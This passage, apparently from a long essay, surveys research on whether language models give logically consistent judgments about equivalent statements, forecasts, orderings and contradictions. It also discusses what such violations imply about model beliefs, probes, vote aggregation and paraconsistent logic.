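−2 ln(√(pq) + √((1 − p)(1 − q))).

The profit is zero only if p = q. A gap of 0.1 gives a larger profit when the forecasts are near 0 or 1. For example, forecasts of 0.01 and 0.11 give a profit of about 0.057. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed if the profit is at least 0.01.

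### Forecasts for reworded questions

Eight models from 2024 were tested on ten rules, including the one for equivalent questions. Each rule had 200 sets of questions based on prediction markets and 300 based on news articles, but o1-preview answered only 50 sets per rule because of its cost. The models answered each question separately.

OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons in writing before it answers, still failed 56% of the paraphrase checks based on markets and 53% of those based on news. It failed the negation checks, which require the probabilities of a statement and its negation to add up to 1, at similar rates of 58% and 52%.

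It is uncertain how much of this comes from the wording, because forecasts for the same question can also vary from run to run. For forecasts near 50%, random variation with a standard deviation of about ten percentage points would be enough to fail half of the paraphrase checks. Paleka and colleagues give a similar example of an election model that varies between runs, but they leave it to future work to estimate each forecaster's variation. Asking every question twice in identical words would provide a baseline and test the forecasts for reflexivity. GPT-4o wrote the reworded questions and a language model then checked them, but some may still differ in meaning from the originals.

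Any tolerance for small differences brings back the problem with "is roughly as tall as". Forecasts of 0.50 and 0.59 pass the check, as do 0.59 and 0.68, but 0.50 and 0.68 fail.

Paleka and colleagues met the same problem when they tried to repair forecasts by combining each question's forecast with the forecast for a paraphrase. If the forecasts for a question, its paraphrase and a paraphrase of that paraphrase are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the repaired forecasts for the first two are about 0.55 and 0.65, which are still 0.1 apart. Repeating the repair made GPT-4o mini's forecasts more consistent on the rule used for the repair but did not reliably make them more accurate.

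A forecaster can pass every paraphrase check by always answering 50%. Among the forecasters that were more accurate than this, inconsistency between paraphrases had a correlation of 0.57 with forecasting error on the market questions, but only 0.13 on the news questions. Violations of the conditional probability rule P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) correlated much more strongly with error, at 0.92 on the market questions and 0.71 on the news questions.

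### Equal probabilities do not establish agreement

Two unrelated coin tosses each have a 0.5 probability of landing heads, but they often come out differently. Checking whether P(A) = P(B) is therefore a test for statements already known to be equivalent. To find out whether a model judges two statements equivalent, the tester has to ask it for the probability that A and B have the same truth value.

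The three axioms have counterparts for these answers. Let d(A, B) be the probability that A and B differ in truth value. Then:

- d(A, A) = 0
- d(A, B) = d(B, A)
- d(A, C) ≤ d(A, B) + d(B, C)

The third rule holds because A and C can differ only if A differs from B or B differs from C. If a model is 90% sure that A agrees with B and 90% sure that B agrees with C, it must be at least 80% sure that A agrees with C. An answer of 85% would therefore be coherent, but 70% would not. With yes-or-no answers, the tester can't tell whether a "no" for A and C comes from a contradiction or from doubt built up over two steps.

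### Probabilities of the next word

Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, gave a model the start of a sentence, such as "A Golden Retriever is a", and measured the probability of the next word instead of asking the model questions. Their tests, called PROBCT, have five subsets of roughly 500 to 1,000 examples each, one of which tests transitivity. If the model supports "dog" after "A Golden Retriever is a" and "mammal" after "Every dog is a", it should also support "mammal" after "A Golden Retriever is a".

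A word can be correct and still have a low probability because many other words would fit. Richardson and colleagues therefore raise each word's odds according to an estimate of how many plausible continuations there are. They compute the probability that the rule holds, treating the predictions as independent. An example passes if this probability is higher than it would be with every prediction at 50%. They tested 12 models before any chat training, with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The table gives the share of examples passed by the smallest and largest model of each family.

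| Model | Transitivity | Implication | Negation | Only one category fits | Only one place fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270M | 81.0% | 79.7% | 18.5% | 48.7% | 18.5% |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 40.4% | 45.2% | 19.2% | 54.7% | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 52.7% | 68.7% | 23.1% | 64.0% | 31.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 35.2% | 50.0% | 22.7% | 60.0% | 16.1% |
| Qwen3, 0.6B | 76.4% | 82.8% | 17.2% | 58.2% | 9.1% |
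| Qwen3, 14B | 56.4% | 64.1% | 20.9% | 65.9% | 12.6% |

The larger models did worse on transitivity and implication. In the implication test, the premise is a specific fact ("A Golden Retriever is a dog") and the conclusion a broader one ("A Golden Retriever is a mammal"). The smallest Gemma model gave the conclusion a higher probability than the premise in 64.7% of examples, and the 12B model did so in 30.1%. The larger models give relatively more probability to the specific word.

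That preference may reflect how people usually write rather than faulty reasoning. People are more likely to write that a Golden Retriever is a dog than that it is a mammal, even though both are true. The adjustment for plausible alternatives doesn't remove this difference, because both words complete the same sentence. Richardson and colleagues warn against concluding that larger models reason worse.

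A model can also do well on PROBCT's transitivity score by seldom accepting the premises, as it can on the plain violation rate. A model breaks the rule only if it accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion. Coin-flip predictions do this one time in eight, so an example passes if the calculated chance of a violation is below 12.5%. Suppose a model gives each premise a probability of 0.9 and the conclusion 0.8. These numbers obey the laws of probability, but the example fails because the calculated chance of a violation is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 16.2%. A model that gives each premise 0.3 and the conclusion zero passes, because the chance of a violation is only 9%.

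This doesn't excuse the low scores for negation, since that rule requires exactly one of the two predictions to hold. Still, PROBCT is only distantly related to agreement judgments. Its transitivity rule concerns category membership, and none of its five tests checks whether paraphrases get matching predictions, although the method could express that rule.

### Dates, places and relatives

Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, tested relations that put things in order. They gave 12 models three sets of 20 dated items and asked about every pair in both orders. They did the same for the relative positions of 20 American cities and 51 states. As with "better than", swapping the two items should reverse the answer.

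To score a model, Lin and colleagues arrange the items in an order that fits its answers well and count the answers that conflict with that order. They divide this count by half the number of answers, because there is always an order that conflicts with at most half of them. GPT-4o's score of 4.2% on the art set therefore means that 8 of its 380 answers conflicted. Their method doesn't always find the best order, so the true inconsistency may be lower than the scores in the table.

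| Model | Art | Ancient | Recent | Cities, east-west | Cities, north-south |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.2% | 13.7% | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8.4% | 18.5% | 4.2% | 0.0% | 1.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 3.7% | 9.5% | 1.1% | 0.0% | 1.1% |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 21.9% | 36.8% | 14.5% | 4.7% | 3.7% |
| o4-mini (reasoning) | 14.7% | 14.7% | 3.7% | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.9% | 25.9% | 27.0% | 82.2% | 25.5% |
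| Qwen3-235B | 21.2% | 57.1% | 63.0% | 74.8% | 75.1% |

The scores combine order effects with failures of transitivity. A model that always answers that the first item is earlier contradicts itself on every pair and scores 100%, even if it has no special difficulty with chains of three items. Some of the highest scores may come from this kind of bias.

Lin and colleagues attribute some of the errors on east-west questions to negative longitudes, which many models compare wrongly. This can't be the whole explanation, because a model that always got such comparisons backwards would put the cities in reverse order and its answers would be perfectly consistent. The mistakes have to be irregular to produce a high score.

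The effect of reasoning is mixed. DeepSeek-R1, built from the same base model as V3, had about half of V3's inconsistency or less on dates, but the same scores on cities. OpenAI's o1-mini and o4-mini did worse than GPT-4o on almost every set, even though they reason in writing and GPT-4o does not. They are smaller and may know fewer dates, and a model that guesses a date afresh for each question can easily contradict itself. When Lin and colleagues put the coordinates of 20 imaginary places in the prompt, o4-mini, GPT-4o and R1 all compared them without error.

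Qwen3-235B doesn't fit this pattern. With the same coordinates in the prompt, it got 63% of the east-west comparisons and 73% of the north-south ones wrong, which is worse than guessing at random. Size alone therefore doesn't ensure accurate answers. Missing knowledge can't explain these errors, so the prompt or the way the program read the answers may have caused them.

In the family test, the models had to work out the relations among 11 people from ten given facts. Those facts determine the answers, so the scores are error rates, ranging from 2.0% for o4-mini to 84.3% for DeepSeek-V2-16B. R1 got 9.8% wrong. In one case it described the same person as a great-grandfather of one relative and a grandmother of another.

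### Reversing an inference

In *Flip It and Reverse It*, an undergraduate thesis at Dartmouth, Smith (2026) tested four models on everyday decisions in six areas. Smith reordered the options, and also swapped the premise with the conclusion the model had chosen. Depending on the model, 46% to 66% of cases were fully consistent. All four models were more consistent when they rated the link between premise and conclusion as more likely. Smith suggests that training gives models a less coherent picture of relations that rarely appear in text.

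Not all of the remaining 34% to 54% of cases are logical errors. Reordering the options shouldn't matter, but swapping premise and conclusion can. Rain makes it likely that someone will carry an umbrella, but a person with an umbrella may be expecting rain that never comes. For a strict rule, logic guarantees the contrapositive, which swaps the two parts and negates both. For example, if everyone carries an umbrella in the rain, then someone without one is not in the rain. The contrapositive can fail when the link is only likely. The lower consistency for unlikely links may also come from close choices, where small random variation can change the answer.

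### Recognising a contradiction

*LogiConBench* supplied the truth labels instead of asking models for their own verdicts. In its main task, models received two to five statements, each labelled true or false, and had to decide whether the labels contradict each other. For example, the labels contradict each other if "The lamp is red" is labelled true and "The lamp is red or the door is open" is labelled false. The benchmark tested 14 models on 1,000 items for each combination of statement count and prompt type. The table shows the scores of six of these models, and guessing would score 50%.

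| Model | Two statements | Five statements | Two, with worked examples | Five, with worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 94.4% | 85.9% | 95.7% | 89.7% |
| GPT-5 | 90.1% | 87.5% | 93.2% | 89.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 89.6% | 79.5% | 92.6% | 84.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 73.9% | 64.0% | 80.1% | 67.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.7% | 57.1% | 82.5% | 74.7% |
| GPT-4o | 33.0% | 31.2% | 46.8% | 38.9% |

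The best models erred mostly by judging consistent statements contradictory. With five statements and no examples, Grok 4 Fast recognised 96.9% of the contradictory sets but only 74.9% of the consistent ones. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on pairs of statements by 24 points, so its score without them partly reflects how it understood the task. GPT-4o's 33% accuracy is too far below 50% to come from guessing, and some of its errors may be replies in the wrong format.

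In a harder task, models must list every combination of labels that avoids a contradiction. For the lamp and the door there are three: both statements true, both false, or only the second true. In its best setting, GPT-5 gave the complete list without errors 34% of the time, averaged over two to five statements. Most other models almost never did. Replacing ordinary facts with false ones made little difference, which suggests the models rely mainly on the form of the statements.

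A third task comes closer to measuring the models' own consistency, because they had to write statements that fit a given set of facts. Grok 4 Fast's statements were consistent 83.6% of the time in groups of two and 42.7% in groups of five. This drop could occur without any special weakness with larger groups. If each statement is right with the same probability, independently of the others, the first figure implies a probability of about 91%, and five such statements would all be right 64% of the time. Only 67% of Grok's groups of five were in the required format. If badly formatted groups count as inconsistent, the expected rate is 67% of 64%, or 43%, almost exactly the measured rate.

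## What a violation shows about a model's beliefs

Jang and colleagues define consistency by reference to what a model believes, and it is natural to describe a model that contradicts itself as having incoherent beliefs. For agreement judgments, the argument behind that description has four steps:

1. A model's verdicts express its beliefs.
2. If its beliefs about what is true are coherent, its verdicts on which statements agree form an equivalence relation.
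3. The verdicts do not form an equivalence relation.
4. Therefore the model's beliefs are incoherent.

The conclusion follows if the three premises are true. The violations in earlier sections support the claim that the verdicts don't form an equivalence relation, at least where there are too many for chance errors to explain. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) checked for chance errors in forecasts by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They worded each of 104 questions in several ways and counted a strong violation if two forecasts for the same event differed by more than 0.2. GPT-3.5 had strong violations on 30.8% of the questions and GPT-4 on 12.5%. To measure randomness, they also repeated questions four times in identical words, a baseline missing from the later study by Paleka and colleagues. Randomness accounted for less than 20% of the strong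 violations.

The other two premises are more doubtful.

### Do verdicts express beliefs?

*BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) defines a system as appearing to believe a statement if its answers are consistent with that statement and with its other beliefs. For example, a system that believes eagles are birds should say so however the question is worded, and should also correctly answer questions about what follows from that, such as whether eagles lay eggs.

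Macaw, the model that answered that a sparrow has no feet, can fail this test, which makes it hard to say what Macaw believes. Kassner and colleagues therefore attribute the beliefs to a larger system that stores Macaw's answers and repairs them. One repair uses a solver, a program that looks for the way to remove contradictions with the lowest total penalty. Suppose Macaw answers that a poodle is a dog, with confidence 0.9, and that a poodle has no tail, with confidence 0.6. Suppose also that the system has a rule, with weight 0.8, that dogs have tails. Keeping both answers violates the rule and has a penalty of 0.8. Changing the answer about being a dog has a penalty of 0.9, and changing the answer about the tail has a penalty of 0.6, so the solver changes the answer about the tail. (The real system also rescales the confidences.) The other repair adds Macaw's earlier answers to the prompt.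 Macaw wrongly answered that a swallow has gills, but it answered correctly when the prompt included its earlier answer that a swallow is not a fish.

On this view, a model may have no settled belief until something compares its raw answers and corrects them, so a contradiction among those answers doesn't by itself show that the model's beliefs are incoherent.

Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021), in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, are more willing to attribute beliefs to the model itself. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that attributing beliefs to an animal is justified if it helps predict what the animal does. They add that a strict definition would exclude many beliefs that people hold. They still require some logical consistency, but treat it as a matter of degree.

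They also edited models to test whether changing one verdict would change only the related ones. If an edit reverses a model's verdict on "A viper is a vertebrate", its verdict on "Vipers are vertebrates" should also change, but its verdict on "Chile is a country" should not. Many of the dependencies they found made no sense. Their models, with about 100 million parameters, also scored below 70% on consistency between paraphrases. They conclude that these models had belief-like qualities only to a limited extent. This is weak evidence about current models, which are far larger.

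A model might accept two equivalent statements only because it has stored each one separately. Counting violations would not detect this, because the model's answers would satisfy the axioms. The editing test could detect it, because reversing the model's verdict on one statement would leave its verdict on the other unchanged.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, doubt that anyone can find a model's beliefs from its behaviour alone. A researcher can learn how confident people are by offering them bets, but a language model can't collect its winnings and may not care about them. On the other hand, researchers can inspect every number inside a model. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal state that plays the role of belief, and they set four requirements:

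- Accuracy: the state is mostly right about settled facts that the model should have learned.
- Coherence: it roughly obeys logic and probability theory, and rewording a sentence doesn't change it.
- Uniformity: the same way of reading it works across different subjects.
- Use: the model relies on it when producing text.

The coherence requirement creates a problem for the argument, because if coherence is part of what makes a state a belief, every violation that counts against coherence also counts against the premise that verdicts express beliefs. A model that breaks the axioms on 2% of triples may well have beliefs, a few of which conflict. A model that breaks them on most triples may be better described as having no beliefs about which statements agree. "Incoherent beliefs" fits only the cases in between, and Herrmann and Levinstein give no threshold for where those cases begin and end.

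### Truth inside the model

A model could also have coherent beliefs and fail to express them. To investigate this, researchers train probes, small separate models that read a language model's internal numbers and estimate some property of the text. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search, which trains a probe for truth without labels that say which statements are true. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true:

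1. Write each yes-or-no question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No".
2. Record the language model's internal state for each version, and remove the average difference between the "Yes" and "No" versions.
3. Train the probe to give each version a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No", so as to minimise the average of (1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term penalises the uninformative answer of 0.5 for both. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, and 0.9 and 0.8 give 1.13. Swapping 0.9 and 0.1 leaves the loss unchanged, so the method can't identify which end of its scale means "true". Agreement judgments have the same limitation.

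According to *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024), these probes often outperform asking the model directly. This suggests that models contain information about truth that their answers don't fully reflect.

Consistency alone doesn't show that a probe has found truth. A probe could give the "Yes" version probability 1 if the question has an even number of words and 0 if it has an odd number, and give the "No" version the opposite. Its loss would be exactly zero, even though its output doesn't depend on the correct answers. Herrmann and Levinstein give more realistic examples of what a consistent probe might track instead of truth, such as whether most Westerners believe the sentence. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) adds that the method assumes truth is the most prominent difference left once the difference between "Yes"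 and "No" is removed, which may be false.

Schouten and colleagues tested how probes respond to context. They gave Llama 2 7B a premise followed by a hypothesis, and compared the model's own choice between "correct" and "incorrect" with the output of several probes. The table shows their results on science questions and SNLI for a probe trained with labels. The "effect" columns show how far an unrelated premise moved the probability of the hypothesis, divided by how far the relevant premise moved it. Ideally, this ratio would be zero.

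| Source of the verdict | Science: accuracy | Science: effect of unrelated premise | SNLI: accuracy | SNLI: effect of unrelated premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own choice | 80% | 0.90 | 69% | 1.41 |
| Probe trained without premises | 93% | 0.90 | 84% | 1.11 |
| Probe trained with premises | 96% | 0.58 | 94% | 0.72 |

The probes were much more accurate than the model's own choices, but not always more coherent. On the science questions, an unrelated premise had the same relative effect on the probe trained without premises as on the model's choices. Even the probe trained with premises responded to irrelevant sentences more than half as strongly as to relevant ones. Accuracy also depended heavily on labels. A variant of contrast-consistent search that used no labels and no premises reached only 63% on the science questions, while the model's own choices reached 80%.

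Schouten and colleagues then altered the internal states of the larger Llama 2 13B. When they moved the state for a premise towards "false", the probability of a hypothesis that followed from it fell by up to about ten percentage points. The model therefore seems to use these states to draw conclusions, which Herrmann and Levinstein require of a belief.

A model could represent truth coherently and still answer incoherently. Suppose it has stored "true" for each of the three boiling-point statements and compares the stored values without error, but answers "no" whenever the second statement contains a decimal point. It will judge that the kelvin statement, which contains 373.15, agrees with the Celsius statement when the kelvin statement comes first but not when it comes second, and that the kelvin statement doesn't agree with itself. These answers violate symmetry and reflexivity even though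 the stored values don't contradict each other. Conversely, a model that answers "yes" to everything satisfies the axioms whatever it has stored.

Checking whether a statement's internal value stays the same when the surrounding text changes is more informative than reading off one value per statement and checking which values match, because answers that come from fixed values always satisfy the axioms, as shown earlier. The results for unrelated premises show that the value often changes. This might also explain some order effects, since the first statement in a question is part of the context for the second. That explanation is a guess, because Schouten and colleagues did not test agreement judgments.

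### Many authors in one model

Language models learn from texts by many people who disagree. Betz and Richardson (2022), in *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, argue that this could make a model inconsistent even if every author is consistent. They suggest that a model's confidence in a sentence follows the share of authors who treat it as true. This amounts to a separate vote on each sentence, and separate votes can produce a contradictory set of results, which philosophers call a discursive dilemma.

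A majority vote over three consistent authors can break transitivity, just as it did over three consistent runs in the earlier example. The table also shows which statements each author considers true.

| | A | B | C | A agrees with B | B agrees with C | A agrees with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First author | true | true | false | yes | no | no |
| Second author | false | true | true | no | yes | no |
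| Third author | true | true | true | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | true | true | true | yes | yes | no |

The majority even considers A and C both true while denying that they have the same truth value.

Betz and Richardson tested the idea by simulating groups of authors who each held consistent views about how to order a set of items. They trained new language models on texts that these simulated authors wrote in a simple artificial language. The models' confidence in a statement roughly followed the share of authors who agreed with it, and their contradictions were about as frequent and severe as those in the authors' collective opinion. The researchers then had each model write out what followed from a few of its current beliefs and trained it on the result, which substantially reduced the contradictions.

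If models work this way, a transitivity violation needn't come from a single confused point of view. The vote shares are coherent as probabilities. In the example, a randomly chosen author has a 1/3 chance of thinking A and B differ, a 1/3 chance of thinking B and C differ, and a 2/3 chance of thinking A and C differ, which is the most that the triangle rule for probabilities allows. The contradiction appears only when the model turns the shares into yes-or-no answers. But Betz and Richardson found that their models were mostly more confident than the vote shares justified. If a model turned each 1/3 into 0.1 and the 2/3 into 0.9, its probabilities would be incoherent too.

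Voting can't explain every kind of violation. An author who thinks that A agrees with B also thinks that B agrees with A, so if authors express both judgments equally often, the two votes have the same result. Symmetry failures therefore need another explanation, such as the reversal curse or a bias towards one position in the prompt. Voting can't explain reflexivity failures either, because each author thinks that a statement agrees with itself.

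Even violations of transitivity can come from voting only if the authors disagree a lot. Any consistent author who denies that A agrees with C must also deny that A agrees with B or that B agrees with C. If more than half of the authors deny that A agrees with C, then more than a quarter must deny the same one of the other two claims. That much disagreement is plausible for disputed questions but not for the boiling point of water. Betz and Richardson's opening example is a model that placed Warsaw north of Berlin, Berlin north of Paris, and Paris north of Warsaw. It is hard to believe that a quarter of the authors who wrote about these cities got one of those comparisons wrong. Betz and Richardson leave open how many of the contradictions in real models come from voting.

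### People are inconsistent too

Another reply is that people have inconsistent beliefs too, and nobody concludes from this that they have no beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein accept this. They say people are coherent enough for theories of belief to apply to them, and that the same could be true of a language model.

Inconsistent beliefs can be reasonable. In the preface paradox, a careful writer believes every claim in their book but admits in the preface that at least one is probably wrong. The writer's beliefs can't all be true, but the admission is sensible. If the book makes 300 claims and each has an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance of at least one error is about 95%.

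The preface paradox can justify transitivity violations more easily in long chains of agreement judgments than in short ones. In a chain of 60 statements, a doubt of about 1% about whether each statement agrees with the next can add up to a doubt of more than half about whether the two ends agree. A model could then reasonably answer "yes" to every step and "no" to the ends. With three statements there are only two steps, so a coherent model can answer "yes", "yes" and "no" only if its doubt about at least one step is above 25%. Neither uncertainty nor the preface paradox can justify a symmetry violation, because the probability that two statements agree is the same in either order.

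Some philosophers also think that a person's beliefs can be fragmented, with different beliefs guiding the person in different situations. David Lewis, for example, wrote that he had once believed that a street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the railway nearby ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs could not all be true, but he could get around town because he seldom needed them all at once.

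A language model that answers each question in a separate conversation could be fragmented in this way. This would fit Qin and colleagues' evidence that models generally store links separately and combine them only when a question requires it. A tester could check for this by showing the model its three conflicting answers together. If the model resolves the conflict correctly, the contradiction came from a failure to bring the relevant beliefs together, as with Macaw and the swallow. If it keeps all three answers, fragmentation is a less convincing explanation.

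These replies show that a model can break the axioms and still have beliefs. But if the statements are precise and the question is whether they have the same truth value, at least one of the three answers is wrong, just as at least one of Lewis's beliefs was.

### More than two truth values

The premise that coherent beliefs yield an equivalence relation assumes that every statement is either true or false, but it also holds with more truth values, because "has the same value as" is an equivalence relation for any number of values. With three values, three statements can all differ from one another, so answering "no" for all three pairs can be coherent. Agreement can fail to be an equivalence relation only if it means something other than having the same value.

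There is some evidence that models distinguish more than true and false. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) trained probes on 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used true statements, false statements, and statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". They found a separate internal signal for the statements about invented things, and the directions for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites. The signal might reflect unfamiliar names rather than the lack of a truth value, and Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that invented names need further validation as a stand-in for what a model doesn't know.

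Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2025), in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, allow a statement to be both true and false. They ask a model separately whether it can verify a statement and whether it can refute it. The four main outcomes are verified only, refuted only, both, and neither. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and a smaller model from each family on 800 question-answer pairs. The models verified and also refuted about 30% of the pairs. The larger models did neither for about 11%, and the smaller ones did neither for about 20%.

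Under ordinary logic, one contradiction of this kind would make the model useless as a source of facts, because a contradiction implies every statement. Suppose "Water boils at 100 degrees" is both true and false. Since it is true, "Water boils at 100 degrees or the moon is made of cheese" is also true. But since it is also false, the moon must be made of cheese. Allen and colleagues use a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not imply every statement. In their logic the last step is invalid, because the statement about water is still true as well as false. That is enough to make the "or" sentence true, so the statement about the moon need not be.

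This logic also changes what the axioms require. Suppose "A agrees with B" means "if A then B, and if B then A", where "if A then B" means "not A, or B". Suppose also that the model verifies A without refuting it, refutes C without verifying it, and both verifies and refutes B. By these definitions, A agrees with B and B agrees with C, but A does not agree with C, so the answers break transitivity without any mistake in the reasoning. A statement that the model neither verifies nor refutes doesn't agree with itself, which breaks reflexivity. Symmetry always holds, because swapping A and B only swaps the two halves of the definition.

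A defender of the model could therefore blame some transitivity and reflexivity violations, but not order effects, on the assumption that there are only two truth values. This defence is weak for ordinary facts. Water doesn't both boil and fail to boil at a given temperature, so a model that verifies and refutes the same claim about it has made a mistake. The model may give both verdicts because it tends to go along with the prompt.

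Paraconsistent logic is better understood as a way to use an unreliable source than as a defence of its answers. Allen and colleagues prove that their system draws all and only the valid conclusions from the model's verdicts, but not that the verdicts are true. They had not yet built a complete reasoner. Contradictory verdicts can still serve as a warning. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the larger models had an F-score of 0.74 on the items they either verified or refuted but not both, compared with 0.66 when they had to judge every item either true or false. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the first figure leaves out about 42% of the items, probably including many of the hardest.

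### Checks without an answer key

A violation can be useful without any theory of belief. Fluri and colleagues wanted to evaluate models on questions whose answers no human knows. Like Manino and colleagues' metamorphic tests, their checks need no answer key, only a rule that the correct answers must obey.

Fluri and colleagues demonstrated the approach on Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess better than any human. Rotating or mirroring the board makes no difference to the game if there are no pawns and castling is impossible. They rotated or mirrored 200,000 such positions. Leela rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, and its rating changed by more than 0.05 for 20.2% of the positions and by more than 0.5 for 0.09%, or about 180 positions. A beginner can see that the ratings conflict without deciding whether Leela has beliefs, although even a grandmaster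 might not know which rating is right.

A violation shows that at least one of a model's answers is wrong, but passing all three axioms doesn't show that the answers are right. For example, a model that calls every pair of statements equivalent passes. Ten statements can be sorted into groups in 115,975 ways, and every one of them passes. That is a tiny fraction of the roughly 35 trillion possible patterns of answers to the 45 pairs, but only one of the sortings is correct.

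Passing one check is weak evidence that a model will pass others. When Fluri and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to consider each question together with its negation, its rate of strong violations of the negation rule fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but its rate of strong violations between paraphrases rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. With only 104 questions, this rise could be due to chance.

Making answers consistent can also make them less accurate, as in the earlier example where one wrong answer about five variables led to three more. If only one of three conflicting answers is correct and the model is least confident about that one, a solver like the one in BeliefBank would change it and leave all three wrong. Kassner and colleagues found that their repairs improved accuracy as well as consistency, but their rules contained facts about the world, such as that dogs have tails, which the axioms of an equivalence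 relation do not. A tester can expose a model that always answers "yes" by including one pair of statements that disagree, but must already know that they do.
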